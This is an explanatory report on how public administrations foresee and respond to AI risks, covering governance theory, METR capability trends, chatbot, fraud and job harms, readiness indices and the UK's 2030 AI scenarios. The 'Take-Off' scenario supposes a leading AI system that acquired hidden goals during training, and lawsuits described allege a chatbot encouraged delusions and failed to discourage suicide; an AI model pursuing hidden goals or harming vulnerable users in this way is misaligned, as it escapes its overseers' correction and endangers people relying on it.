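# How public administrations anticipate and respond to AI risks: institutional mechanisms and their limits

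## What anticipating and responding to AI risk requires of a government

Governments manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) by trying to foresee harm, notice it when it begins and act before it spreads. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) adopts the three risk categories of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks; malfunctions, where a system gives unreliable or unsafe output in ordinary operation; and systemic risks, such as disrupted labour markets or power concentrated in few hands. A wave of AI-assisted fraud may require action within days, while job losses may take years to show up in statistics and officials cannot halt them directly.

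The state faces AI risks in two roles. As guardian, it protects the public from AI systems that private companies build and sell. As user, it runs AI systems that can wrongly refuse someone a benefit or flag an honest taxpayer for fraud. Public bodies are under pressure to adopt more AI systems for work that Xavier lists as including inspection, fraud detection, policy analysis and support for adjudication.

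As a guardian, a government depends on information that companies hold. In *Agile Governance Update*, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, METI (2022), wrote that the private sector now has overwhelmingly more information than the public sector, and considered this one of the main reasons traditional regulation struggles. As a user, a government can examine its own case files and can usually stop using a tool without any new legal power. But the agency that should report a fault is the one that committed it, and a supplier may hold the technical details. Xavier is firm that a public body cannot pass its responsibility on to the supplier.

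Several institutions have developed around the guardian role. AI security institutes, some called AI safety institutes, are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Britain launched the first in November 2023. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024 and taking effect in stages, bans a few uses of AI, places heavier duties on systems that pose greater risks, and has separate rules for the makers of general-purpose models. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, influences regulation through principles, definitions and data that governments borrow for their own laws, but it is not itself a regulator.

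### Why governments tend to act late

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and bodies that govern it. A petrol-engined car appeared in Germany in 1886, for example, and METI notes that automobile traffic law followed only in 1909. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) gathered evidence that the gap was widening from both sides. Gary Marchant's chapter contrasted exponential growth in computing power and biological knowledge with legislatures, agencies and courts that had become slower to react over the preceding decades.

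Some of the lag comes from how legislators draft laws. In one of Marchant's cases, the US Congress tied localities' air-quality requirements to an ozone standard and made no allowance for changes to it. The same statute ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically, so the problem was foreseeable when the law was written. According to METI, part of the cause is structural. Ministries write detailed duties industry by industry, while digital services combine several industries, so a rule may fit badly on the day it takes effect. It can also be hard to identify who is responsible when an autonomous system causes an accident.

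Andrew Askland, who introduced the Marchant volume, took seriously the idea of letting researchers work and regulating only when a product nears the market, but saw two problems with it. Regulators would have to learn the technology at the last moment, and they might find it already "locked in", meaning so bound up with other technical and economic systems that changing it is difficult or impossible.

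Lock-in is half of what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described in 1980. Early on, a government could change a technology's course but knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his description of the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". The car is the usual illustration. In 1908 nobody could have predicted leaded petrol and urban smog; today everyone can see the effects, but whole cities depend on cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes much of the difficulty of late control to the groups that form around a technology and gain an interest in keeping it.

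Faster lawmaking would solve the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because a parliament that could pass a law in a week would still not know which law to pass in a technology's first year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for this problem in AI. As Xavier explains it, acting early may entrench weak or badly aimed measures, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

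Collingridge thought control was possible and proposed remedies, though Genus and Stirling complain that later writers engage with these far less often than they cite the dilemma. The remedies include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose performance tolerates error, and managing entrenchment. For a tax office, keeping options open might mean retaining enough trained staff to process returns without the AI system and having a contract it can end. Collingridge also held that a society can change course more easily with many small units than with a few very large ones that rely on specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. AI fits this advice poorly, because the most capable models come from a handful of companies with enormous data centres.

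### Seeing early and changing course

Anticipatory governance means building the ability to explore possible futures into ordinary government decisions, so that governments can act before harm occurs. The idea developed around nanotechnology in the United States. *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) names three components: foresight (exploring plausible futures), engagement (involving the public) and integration (bringing reflection on social consequences into scientific work while it is under way). David Guston, a co-author, later defined anticipatory governance as a capacity spread through society for managing emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". Guston's last clause is a direct response to Collingridge. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (Guston, 2014) also addresses critics' objections, including that the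 public knew almost nothing about nanotechnology and that working so closely with scientists made the enterprise complicit in their hubris.

The OECD extended the idea from laboratory research to public administration. Its *Anticipatory Innovation Governance* (2020) centres its definition on a broad capacity "to actively explore possibilities, experiment, and continuously learn". Here civil servants must do the anticipating, and the subject may be ageing or climate as well as technology.

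Agile governance means governing in short cycles of acting, measuring and revising, instead of setting rules once for many years. The word "agile" comes from software. In 2001 a group of programmers published the *Manifesto for Agile Software Development*, which valued "responding to change over following a plan". Agile teams release a small working piece, watch how people use it, and revise it, whereas older methods specified the whole product in advance.

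METI turned the method into a model of government in its 2020 and 2021 reports and restated the model in its 2022 report. The model starts from shared goals and an analysis of current conditions and risks. Those involved then design a governance system, which for METI includes technology and organisations as well as rules. They put the system into operation, disclose how it works, and evaluate it. In an inner cycle, they check whether the system is meeting its goals and return to its design. In an outer cycle, they go back further and reassess the conditions and the goals themselves. For example, a rule might require a medical chatbot to refer emergencies to a doctor. In the inner cycle, officials check whether the chatbot does so and tighten the rule if it does not. In the outer cycle, they consider whether the rule still addresses the main danger once patients have begun using the chatbot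 to manage their prescriptions.

METI also wanted government to become a facilitator, with businesses taking the central role in making and monitoring rules. This is separate from revising rules faster, since a regulator can revise its rules every six months and still write them itself. It is also more contestable, because it gives much of the monitoring to firms that already know more than the state does. Faster revision has drawbacks too. In the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* (2021), member governments acknowledged that flexible rules may leave officials with more discretion and more case-by-case trade-offs, which they then have to justify to the public.

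Official usage blurs anticipatory and agile governance. The same Recommendation, nominally about agility, asks for horizon scanning, the regular search for early signs of change that could matter to policy. The OECD's later framework makes agile regulation one part of anticipatory governance. The distinction is still useful because a government can spot change early (anticipation) without being able to change course quickly (agility), and vice versa. Separate OECD guidance similarly distinguishes adapting to changes in the current system from exploring options that may challenge that system.

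A ministry may have a capable foresight unit whose work never reaches the people drafting the law. The OECD, in *Anticipatory governance*, calls this an "impact gap" between knowledge about the future and its use, and it appears to be typical. Tõnurist and Orlik (2025), in *Towards anticipatory governance guidelines for public sector organisations*, report that systematic use of anticipatory governance is not widespread and that its processes are too weakly connected to policy development. The opposite failure is a regulator that revises its rules quickly but learns of each new harm only when victims report it.

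### The OECD's five elements

The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, which ministers welcomed in 2024, combines both ideas in five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) applies them to AI.

Guiding values are the agreed ends of policy. The main example is the OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and updated in May 2024. They consist of five principles about values, such as respect for human rights and transparency, and five recommendations to governments. Strategic intelligence is the collection and analysis of information for long-term decisions. It includes both foresight and watching events as they happen. The OECD watches events with a monitor that uses machine learning to find AI incidents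 in the news, though Perset and colleagues concede that relying on media reports most likely makes this picture incomplete. For foresight, an OECD expert group identified 21 potential benefits of future AI, 38 potential risks and 66 possible policy responses, and then had to prioritise because no government could pursue all of them.

Stakeholder engagement ranges from publishing information, through consultation, to shared decision-making. Perset and colleagues say governments should consult citizens only when citizens can still influence the decision, a condition many public consultations would probably not meet. Agile regulation includes technical standards, expectations that companies carry out due diligence, and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for testing a product for a limited time, sometimes under relaxed rules. International co-operation matters because a system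 built in one country can do harm in another. Its most concrete result so far may be the OECD's definition of an AI system, which the European Union, the Council of Europe and the United States all use in laws, frameworks or guidance.

The framework is a sensible checklist, but the evidence behind it is thin. Perset and colleagues draw mainly on the OECD's own activities, and they show that each element exists but not that it has prevented harm. None of the five elements specifically covers what officials should do on the day something goes wrong.

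### Policy capacity

Whether a government can do any of this depends on its policy capacity, meaning the analytical, operational and political resources it needs to make and carry out policy.

Analytical capacity is the ability to find out what is happening and what it means. Suppose a ministry is choosing an AI system to read medical claims, and a supplier cites an excellent benchmark score. Xavier warns against assuming that a system with a high benchmark score will be reliable in an institution, because AI progress is uneven and a system may solve hard problems but fail on some that look easier. The ministry needs someone who knows this and can design a trial using the medical claims it handles.

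Operational capacity is the ability to get things done with the staff, data and procedures at hand. An agency that uses AI to detect benefit fraud has this capacity if it logs the system's recommendations, its caseworkers know how to override them, and it can keep paying people while the system is off. Xavier would require every high-impact public AI project to have a plan for these things.

Political capacity is the authority and support to act when action is unwelcome. A minister who suspends a popular AI service will face objections from its users, its supplier and probably the finance ministry. Xavier advises senior officials to approve in advance the thresholds for escalating a report to the people with the authority to act on it. Where nobody clearly holds that responsibility, Xavier expects AI adoption to swing between underuse and uncontrolled experimentation.

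A government can hire analysts fairly quickly if it pays enough. Political capacity is harder to acquire with money, and without enough of it, the work of analysts and engineers can be wasted. For example, a faulty system can stay in use if nobody orders it disconnected, even when analysts have found the fault and engineers are ready to act.

### The five steps of a response

A government's response time runs from the first harm until a remedy takes effect. It divides into five consecutive steps.

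| Step | It ends when |
|---|---|
| Detection | someone recognises the harm and connects it with an AI system |
| Reporting | the information reaches a public body able to assess it |
| Triage | officials have judged how serious the case is and passed it to people with authority to act |
| Decision | those people choose a measure |
| Implementation | the measure takes effect |

Suppose a benefits office runs a chatbot that misstates who qualifies for housing support. After 60 days, a charity notices a pattern among the people it advises, and the complaint takes another 20 days to reach the right department. Officials take 5 days to assess it and 10 to decide what to do, and technicians take 5 to correct the chatbot. Halving the detection time would cut the 100-day total by 30 days, compared with 5 for halving the decision time. These numbers are invented, but in general, halving the longest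 step saves the most time, and ministers often don't control that step.

The share of time each step takes depends on the remedy and the state's role. An agency can withdraw its own chatbot in an afternoon, but it may need a legal power before it can restrict a private company's product. If parliament has to create that power, implementation can take longer than the other four steps combined. Detection tends to be slow when harms build up gradually across many people who each see only their own case.

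Anticipatory and agile governance act on different parts of this sum. Agile methods mainly shorten decision and implementation, though frequent evaluation also helps with detection. Anticipation can move some of the work earlier. If a government test reveals a dangerous capability before release, officials may be able to act before anyone is harmed. Xavier proposes "if-then" triggers for the same purpose. Officials agree beforehand that a certain capability or pattern of incidents will automatically lead to independent review, tighter access or suspension, so they make most of the decision in calmer conditions. However, a trigger tied to the wrong indicator may suspend a harmless service or miss a harmful one. Xavier did not test the proposal on a working agency, and it is unclear how many ministers would let an automatic suspension of a popular service stand.

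## The gap between public policy and the harms it is meant to prevent

Public policy can fail to prevent a harm because it comes too late or because it does not address that harm. A parliament might pass a strong law on voice-cloning fraud five years after the first case, or pass one within months that does not help any victim recover money. Delay is easier to measure, although the best-known figures measure the capabilities of AI systems and only indirectly reflect their effects on people.

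### AI progress over the life of a bill

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. It gives the example of a rule that bases a developer's duties on how much computing power it used to train a model. Developers have since learned to improve models by letting them compute for longer when answering, which a training threshold does not count. The EU's AI Act contains such a threshold.

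The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes figures from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on software tasks and ranks each task by how long a human expert needs for it. In March 2024, the best systems had about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert 4 minutes. By February 2026, the figure was 12 hours, or 180 times as long. These figures imply that the task length doubled roughly every three months.

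Suppose a law takes two years from first draft to first effect. If the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power of 24/*d* over that time. METR (2026) put the doubling time at around seven months for 2019 to 2025, which gives about 11-fold growth. A three-month doubling time gives 256-fold growth. If the best system could manage a ten-minute task when drafting began, then by the time the law took effect, the best system could manage a task of just under two hours at the slower rate, or about 43 hours at the faster rate. Two years is also quick for a major law. The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, enough for roughly 50-fold growth even at the slower rate.

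METR's November 2026 figures fall between the two rates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would grow about 100-fold over the span of a two-year law.

These multiples are uncertain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's own account of the update, warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate. If the 4-minute starting point is right, the doubling time was between 2.3 and 3.6 months, and capabilities grew between about 100-fold and 1,300-fold over two years. The uncertainty is partly due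 to how METR measured human times. In its earlier set, it timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The human times in the new set are also mostly estimates.

METR's time horizon trend is more robust than any single estimate in it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation with the uncertainty about human completion times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

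A doubling also does not always mean the same gain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. The British figures start at 4 minutes, so nearly three of the 7.5 doublings fall in the range where a doubling requires little improvement.

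### Why task length does not measure harm

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour result does not mean AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. In the November update, METR asked models to design tests that its researchers could use, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), staff found none of the designs useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares projections from METR's chart with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

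Even a perfect measure of capability would miss much of the harm. A fraudster needs a convincing voice for a two-minute phone call, and a chatbot can harm a distressed teenager in a single reply. Neither requires a system that can complete a week of software work. The damage depends more on how many people use a system, who they are and what protects them. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

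The 256-fold figure is a reason to expect that the products on sale when a law takes effect will differ from the ones its drafters had in mind. It does not mean that harm grows 256-fold while a bill is in committee, so finding out whether policy has kept up with a harm requires tracking the harm itself.

### Three harms, from warning to rule

The table gives early, well-documented dates for three social harms. Someone may well find an older warning or an older victim.

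| Harm | Warning | Documented harm | Binding rule aimed at it | From harm to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and vulnerable users | 1976 | March 2023 | November 2025 (New York) | 32 months |
| AI-enabled fraud and impersonation | February 2018 | March 2019 | January 2023 (China); February 2024 (US) | 46 and 59 months |
| Job displacement | September 2013 | 2023 | Mostly monitoring | Still open |

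Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, warned in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that brief contact with a simple program could induce delusional thinking in normal people. Italy's data protection authority was the first regulator to act on a similar worry. In February 2023 it ordered Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the danger to children and emotionally fragile people. The next month a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had confided in a chatbot for six weeks. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October.

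New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. A similar California law took effect in January 2026 and adds duties towards children, including reminding them at least every three hours to take a break. The EU has banned AI that exploits a person's age or disability since February 2025, but only where it materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, which is hard to establish for a friendly conversation.

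The two state laws leave a good deal out. California's extra duties apply only when an operator knows that a user is a minor, and the law does not require operators to check users' ages. The crisis procedure it requires covers suicide and self-harm, so a chatbot that feeds a user's delusions may still comply with the law.

State governments have sued over some of the remaining harms. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They accuse the chatbot of encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and failing to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI, which also faces more than a dozen private suits, points to what it calls "industry-leading age-specific protections".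 The suits could establish legal duties that no legislature has enacted, but a judgment may take years.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) warned that synthetic speech would make it easy to impersonate people. Thirteen months later, in March 2019, the head of a British energy firm transferred €220,000 after a phone call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company. Fraudsters had extended the method to video by January 2024, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about US$25 million after a conference call with fake colleagues.

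Fraud was already a crime, so the new rules address the tools used to commit it. China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require providers to label synthetic media and to have users get consent before editing another person's face or voice. In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an existing law on automated calls covers AI-generated voices, so callers who use them need the recipient's prior consent.

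Labelling and consent rules bind companies that obey the law, but a criminal can run an openly available model at home and leave the label off. A banking rule that isn't specific to AI has probably done the most for British victims. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000. The rule doesn't cover transfers abroad. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still listed deepfake fraud among the harms people were suffering (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). It is hard to say whether any of these rules has reduced the losses because, as Bengio and colleagues note, systematic data on the frequency and severity of such crimes remain limited.

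**Job displacement.** *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Evidence of losses from generative AI came ten years later, and the losses were much smaller. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2023) found that freelance writers and editors on one online platform won about 2% fewer jobs a month after ChatGPT's release and earned about 5% less. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 13% relative fall in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Yale Budget Lab, 2025) found no discernible disruption in the US labour market as a whole.

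Governments have mostly responded to labour displacement by monitoring it. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers to state on their mass-layoff notices whether automation was a cause. Britain's Government Office for Science now treats labour displacement as a separate major uncertainty, whereas its earlier scenarios included it under how widely people adopt AI.

Layoff notices are a poor way to track this harm. They rely on employers to report their own reasons for layoffs, and an employer that only stops hiring graduates files no notice. If the finding about young workers is right, much of the early damage may come from this reduced hiring. Monitoring also doesn't replace lost income. Ordinary unemployment benefits and retraining schemes do some of that, but governments designed them for workers who lose one job and look for a similar one, and it is unclear how well they would work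 if AI displaced a whole occupation.

### What readiness indices measure

Three timelines are a small sample. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries as of 31 August 2026. Researchers answered yes or no to 130 factual questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers, from S at the top to D, on each of 22 indicators. The report gives no overall scores or rankings. The top two tiers, S and A, count as "relatively stable arrangements".

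| Indicator (shortened) | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | about two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | about two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | more than half |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | around 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | under 40% |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | under 30% |
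| Reporting incidents and near misses | around a quarter |
| Controls on deployment | about a fifth |

Countries do best at tasks that ministry officials can complete from their desks. They are also better prepared to monitor risks in general than to receive reports of particular incidents or respond to them. Britain fits this pattern in one respect, even though it has one of the world's strongest testing bodies. Narayan told Parliament that the government was taking "the first steps" towards a plan for dealing with serious harm caused by AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). The government was also considering how operators of essential services might report near misses, Narayan said.

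The tiers are easier to reach than their label suggests. For the indicator on laws, a country reaches tier A if it has at least one item from a list of AI rules and has taken at least one regulatory action against a specific AI product. Pending bills count as rules and opening an investigation counts as action, so a country with one of each would have "relatively stable arrangements" in law. However, a "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so a government that plans for incidents in secret scores badly.

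The index also doesn't match the three harms closely. None of the 130 questions is about protecting minors, or about income support or retraining for displaced workers. Qiao and colleagues link their indicators to broad groups of risk, but for effects on employment and education they have to rely on general indicators such as public participation and capacity building.

An index like this can show which arrangements are rare and, if Qiao and colleagues repeat it each year, could show whether countries are adding them. It cannot show that a tier A country suffers less harm than a tier C country, because nobody has measured the harm in either. Comparisons by wealth are also weak, since the lower-middle- and low-income group contains only three countries.

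### Whether existing law already covers the harm

In their scoring, Qiao and colleagues count general cybersecurity or data-protection rules only if these explicitly mention AI. Critics of AI-specific legislation would say that this method is bound to find gaps, since fraud, product liability and consumer protection law applies whatever tool the wrongdoer used.

There is good evidence that existing law can respond quickly to AI harms. Italy restricted Replika under ordinary data-protection law more than two years before any of the chatbot laws took effect. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received automated calls imitating President Biden's voice. The FCC was able to issue a ruling on such calls 18 days later because Congress had passed the underlying statute in 1991. Private lawsuits may have worked quickly too. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s in November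 2025, while facing lawsuits from several families and before California's chatbot law was in force.

General law has done less well at settling what companies owe people. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims in the Setzer case to proceed and treated the app as a product whose design could be defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the design was defective. A New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant who had commissioned the fake Biden calls, although the FCC had fined him $6 million.

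Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI. Victims may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, especially when the company does not publish its risk management records. Responsibility may be split between the firm that trained the model, the firm that built the app, the organisation that deployed it and the user. Legislators can fix some of these problems without a special law on AI. For example, the EU has revised its product liability directive to treat software as a product, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

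The objection is weakest on jobs. An employer that replaces a worker with a cheaper machine has usually committed no legal wrong, so there is nobody to sue. General law does sometimes protect workers. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, arbitrators held that adopting AI did not by itself entitle a company to dismiss an employee. But that protects only people who already have contracts, not those who are never hired.

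Judging by these three harms, existing law covers more than the readiness figures imply, but mainly after someone has been hurt. Fraud was already illegal, but victims lacked a way to get their money back. In the case of teenagers, the company had no duty to act before a crisis.

### The price of acting early

Early rules can cause harm, which is one half of the evidence dilemma. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the companion chatbot law but vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots. He argued that the bill's restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a ban for minors, who would then lose whatever help the products gave them. Similarly, a government that had taxed automation heavily in 2013 to protect jobs, based on the 47% estimate, would have done so at the start of a decade in which US unemployment fell to its lowest level in more than fifty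 years.

Uncertainty about how often a harm occurs is a serious argument against expensive or irreversible measures, but a weak one against cheap ones. Requiring a company to have a procedure for suicidal users costs it little, even if the danger turns out to be rarer than it looks. A ban or a tax on automation needs much firmer evidence, because people who were never at risk also lose something.

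Policymakers who wait for evidence also assume that it will arrive. Bengio and colleagues find that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it difficult to tell how well current practices reduce risk. A duty to report incidents costs less than most regulation and would supply some of the missing evidence. Only around a quarter of the countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed have stable arrangements for incident reporting.

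## Foresight: horizon scanning and scenarios

A foresight unit is a team of officials who help the rest of government think about conditions several years ahead. It is best known for producing scenarios, each a coherent account of one possible future. Officials use scenarios to test plans under the conditions described, and forecasts to judge how likely an event is.

Planning around a single forecast is risky. Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Preparedness* (2024), an expert assessment of 30 OECD and EU countries, finds that Irish policymakers rely almost entirely on single forecasts, and that this contributed to the country's 2008 financial crisis. Ireland's development plan to 2030 still uses one population projection.

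### From signals to scenarios

Foresight work starts with horizon scanning, and Germany's research ministry has run one of the more regular systems. Every six months from 2019 to mid-2022, its scanning office identified or updated 50 to 60 topics and wrote a short description of each. The Zukunftskreis (Future Circle), a committee of experts from science, business and culture, discussed them and chose some for detailed study, beginning with how people's values are changing. Ministers won't read 60 briefings twice a year, so this sorting is necessary, but it involves guesswork. According to Sustainable Governance Indicators, the German government had not systematically analysed the possibility of a Russian attack on Ukraine or a sudden halt to Russian gas.

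The unit next identifies the critical uncertainties, which are the factors that are both very important and hard to predict. AI capability in 2030 is one, so it should differ between scenarios. Population ageing also matters, but it is fairly predictable, so it can be part of the background in every scenario.

The British government's AI scenarios are a well-documented example. For the first edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), officials consulted more than 70 experts and chose five critical uncertainties: AI's capability, who owns and can use it, its safety, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. They gave each uncertainty two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 (2⁵) possible futures.

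To narrow down the 32 futures, the British team used morphological analysis, which means comparing outcomes in pairs and discarding combinations that make no sense. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, so there are 40 judgements to make. Ruling out one combination, such as barely improved AI spreading through the whole economy, would remove eight of the 32 futures, because the other three uncertainties can still vary in 2 × 2 × 2 ways. The team was left with 13 futures, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

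This procedure builds current beliefs about which developments occur together into the scenarios. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used, although law, culture or limited access could prevent this. None of its five current scenarios combines strong capability with low adoption. A health department that wants to plan for excellent systems hospitals are not allowed to use would have to write that scenario itself.

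### The five British scenarios and their revision

Officials produced the first edition quickly, to inform Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. They warned that they might have missed evidence and that parts could soon be out of date. The document is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025. A new edition replaced it in June 2026.

The new edition counts labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, because a hospital may use AI on every ward and still employ as many nurses as before. It also scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

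| Scenario | Capability | Model access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for model access means that many developers compete and the best systems are cheap and open to all. A score of 1 for capability still means much better AI than in early 2026. The scores are rough judgements, and the document is not fully consistent. The main text gives Slow Burn a 3 for access, while an annex gives it a 2.

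In the Slow Burn scenario, progress slows after 2028 as computing power and specialised data run short. AI handles routine digital work under fairly close supervision, and most of the jobs lost are junior ones. In Open Frontier, AI is as capable as in Slow Burn, but models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best. Prices are low and more countries can compete, while criminals automate cyberattack campaigns that last for weeks.

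In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, yet people stay involved in most tasks, unemployment is stable and allied countries share safety standards. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but two American companies supply most of it and employers use it to replace staff. In Take-Off, AI systems speed up AI research and outperform experts at nearly every cognitive task. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training, and the people in charge dismiss the warnings because they are racing China.

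Slow Burn replaced a scenario called "AI Disappoints", which the Government Office for Science now considers too pessimistic about progress. Even if research stalled, companies would keep finding new uses for the systems they had. Take-Off combines two earlier scenarios. One of them, "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", centred on the worry that a system had become too capable for anyone to evaluate fully. That scenario scored 4 out of 5 for safety, while Take-Off scores 1. Augmented Growth is new. The first edition deliberately contained no largely favourable future, because most of the experts consulted thought that reaching one would require government action.

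The lower end of the range already looks doubtful. In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI systems in 2030 "remain limited at producing novel insights". Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that by October 2026, within four months of the scenarios' publication, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. The two scenarios may still be right about negotiation or strategy, where answers are harder to check than in mathematics. But a department that uses Slow Burn as its cautious case should probably raise the level of capability it assumes first.

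### Why the scenarios omit likelihoods and British policy

The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely each scenario is, because it regards the future of AI as deeply uncertain: experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the range of outcomes, and more data will not resolve this. The scenarios also overlap, since the real future may mix several of them or move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. And a scenario as detailed as Take-Off is almost certain not to happen exactly as written, so its probability would be misleadingly small.

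Without probabilities for the scenarios, it can be hard to decide which precautions to fund. Suppose a precaution costs £20 million and would save £500 million if something like Transformation Economy came about. It is worth buying if the chance of that is above 4% (20 divided by 500). Officials may be able to agree that the chance is well over 4%, in which case they don't need an exact figure. If the precaution cost £200 million, the threshold would be 40%, and the scenarios would not help them decide.

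Departments also make their own judgements of likelihood, sometimes implicitly. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning, it treated highly capable AI as a given and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, dropping both scenarios in which progress slows. Given the events of 2026, that judgement was probably sound, but it was still uncertain.

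The scenarios are also "policy off", meaning that the British government does nothing new in them. This lets officials use them to test what a new policy would change. If Transformation Economy already included a generous retraining programme, they could not use it to find out what such a programme would change. Leaving out new policy also makes the scenarios somewhat less realistic. In Transformation Economy, there are mass protests and AI is the decisive political issue, yet the government does not respond. The Government Office for Science itself called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. In addition, when the health and finance ministries test their plans separately, each is testing against a world in which the other has no plan.

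### Testing one policy in two scenarios

A hypothetical grant could pay to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI, funded by a payroll levy on employers. Under the British guidance, officials should ask what would help or hinder a policy in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what they should change now. Comparing the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios is useful because AI is equally capable in both, so any difference in the result has another cause.

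In Augmented Growth, the grant works much as its designers hoped. Some jobs disappear, but companies create many new ones in building and supervising AI systems. Wages rise, so the levy brings in more money, and claims stay manageable. The grant's main weakness is that it excludes people whose low-skilled jobs become harder and less rewarding, because only those who have lost a job can claim.

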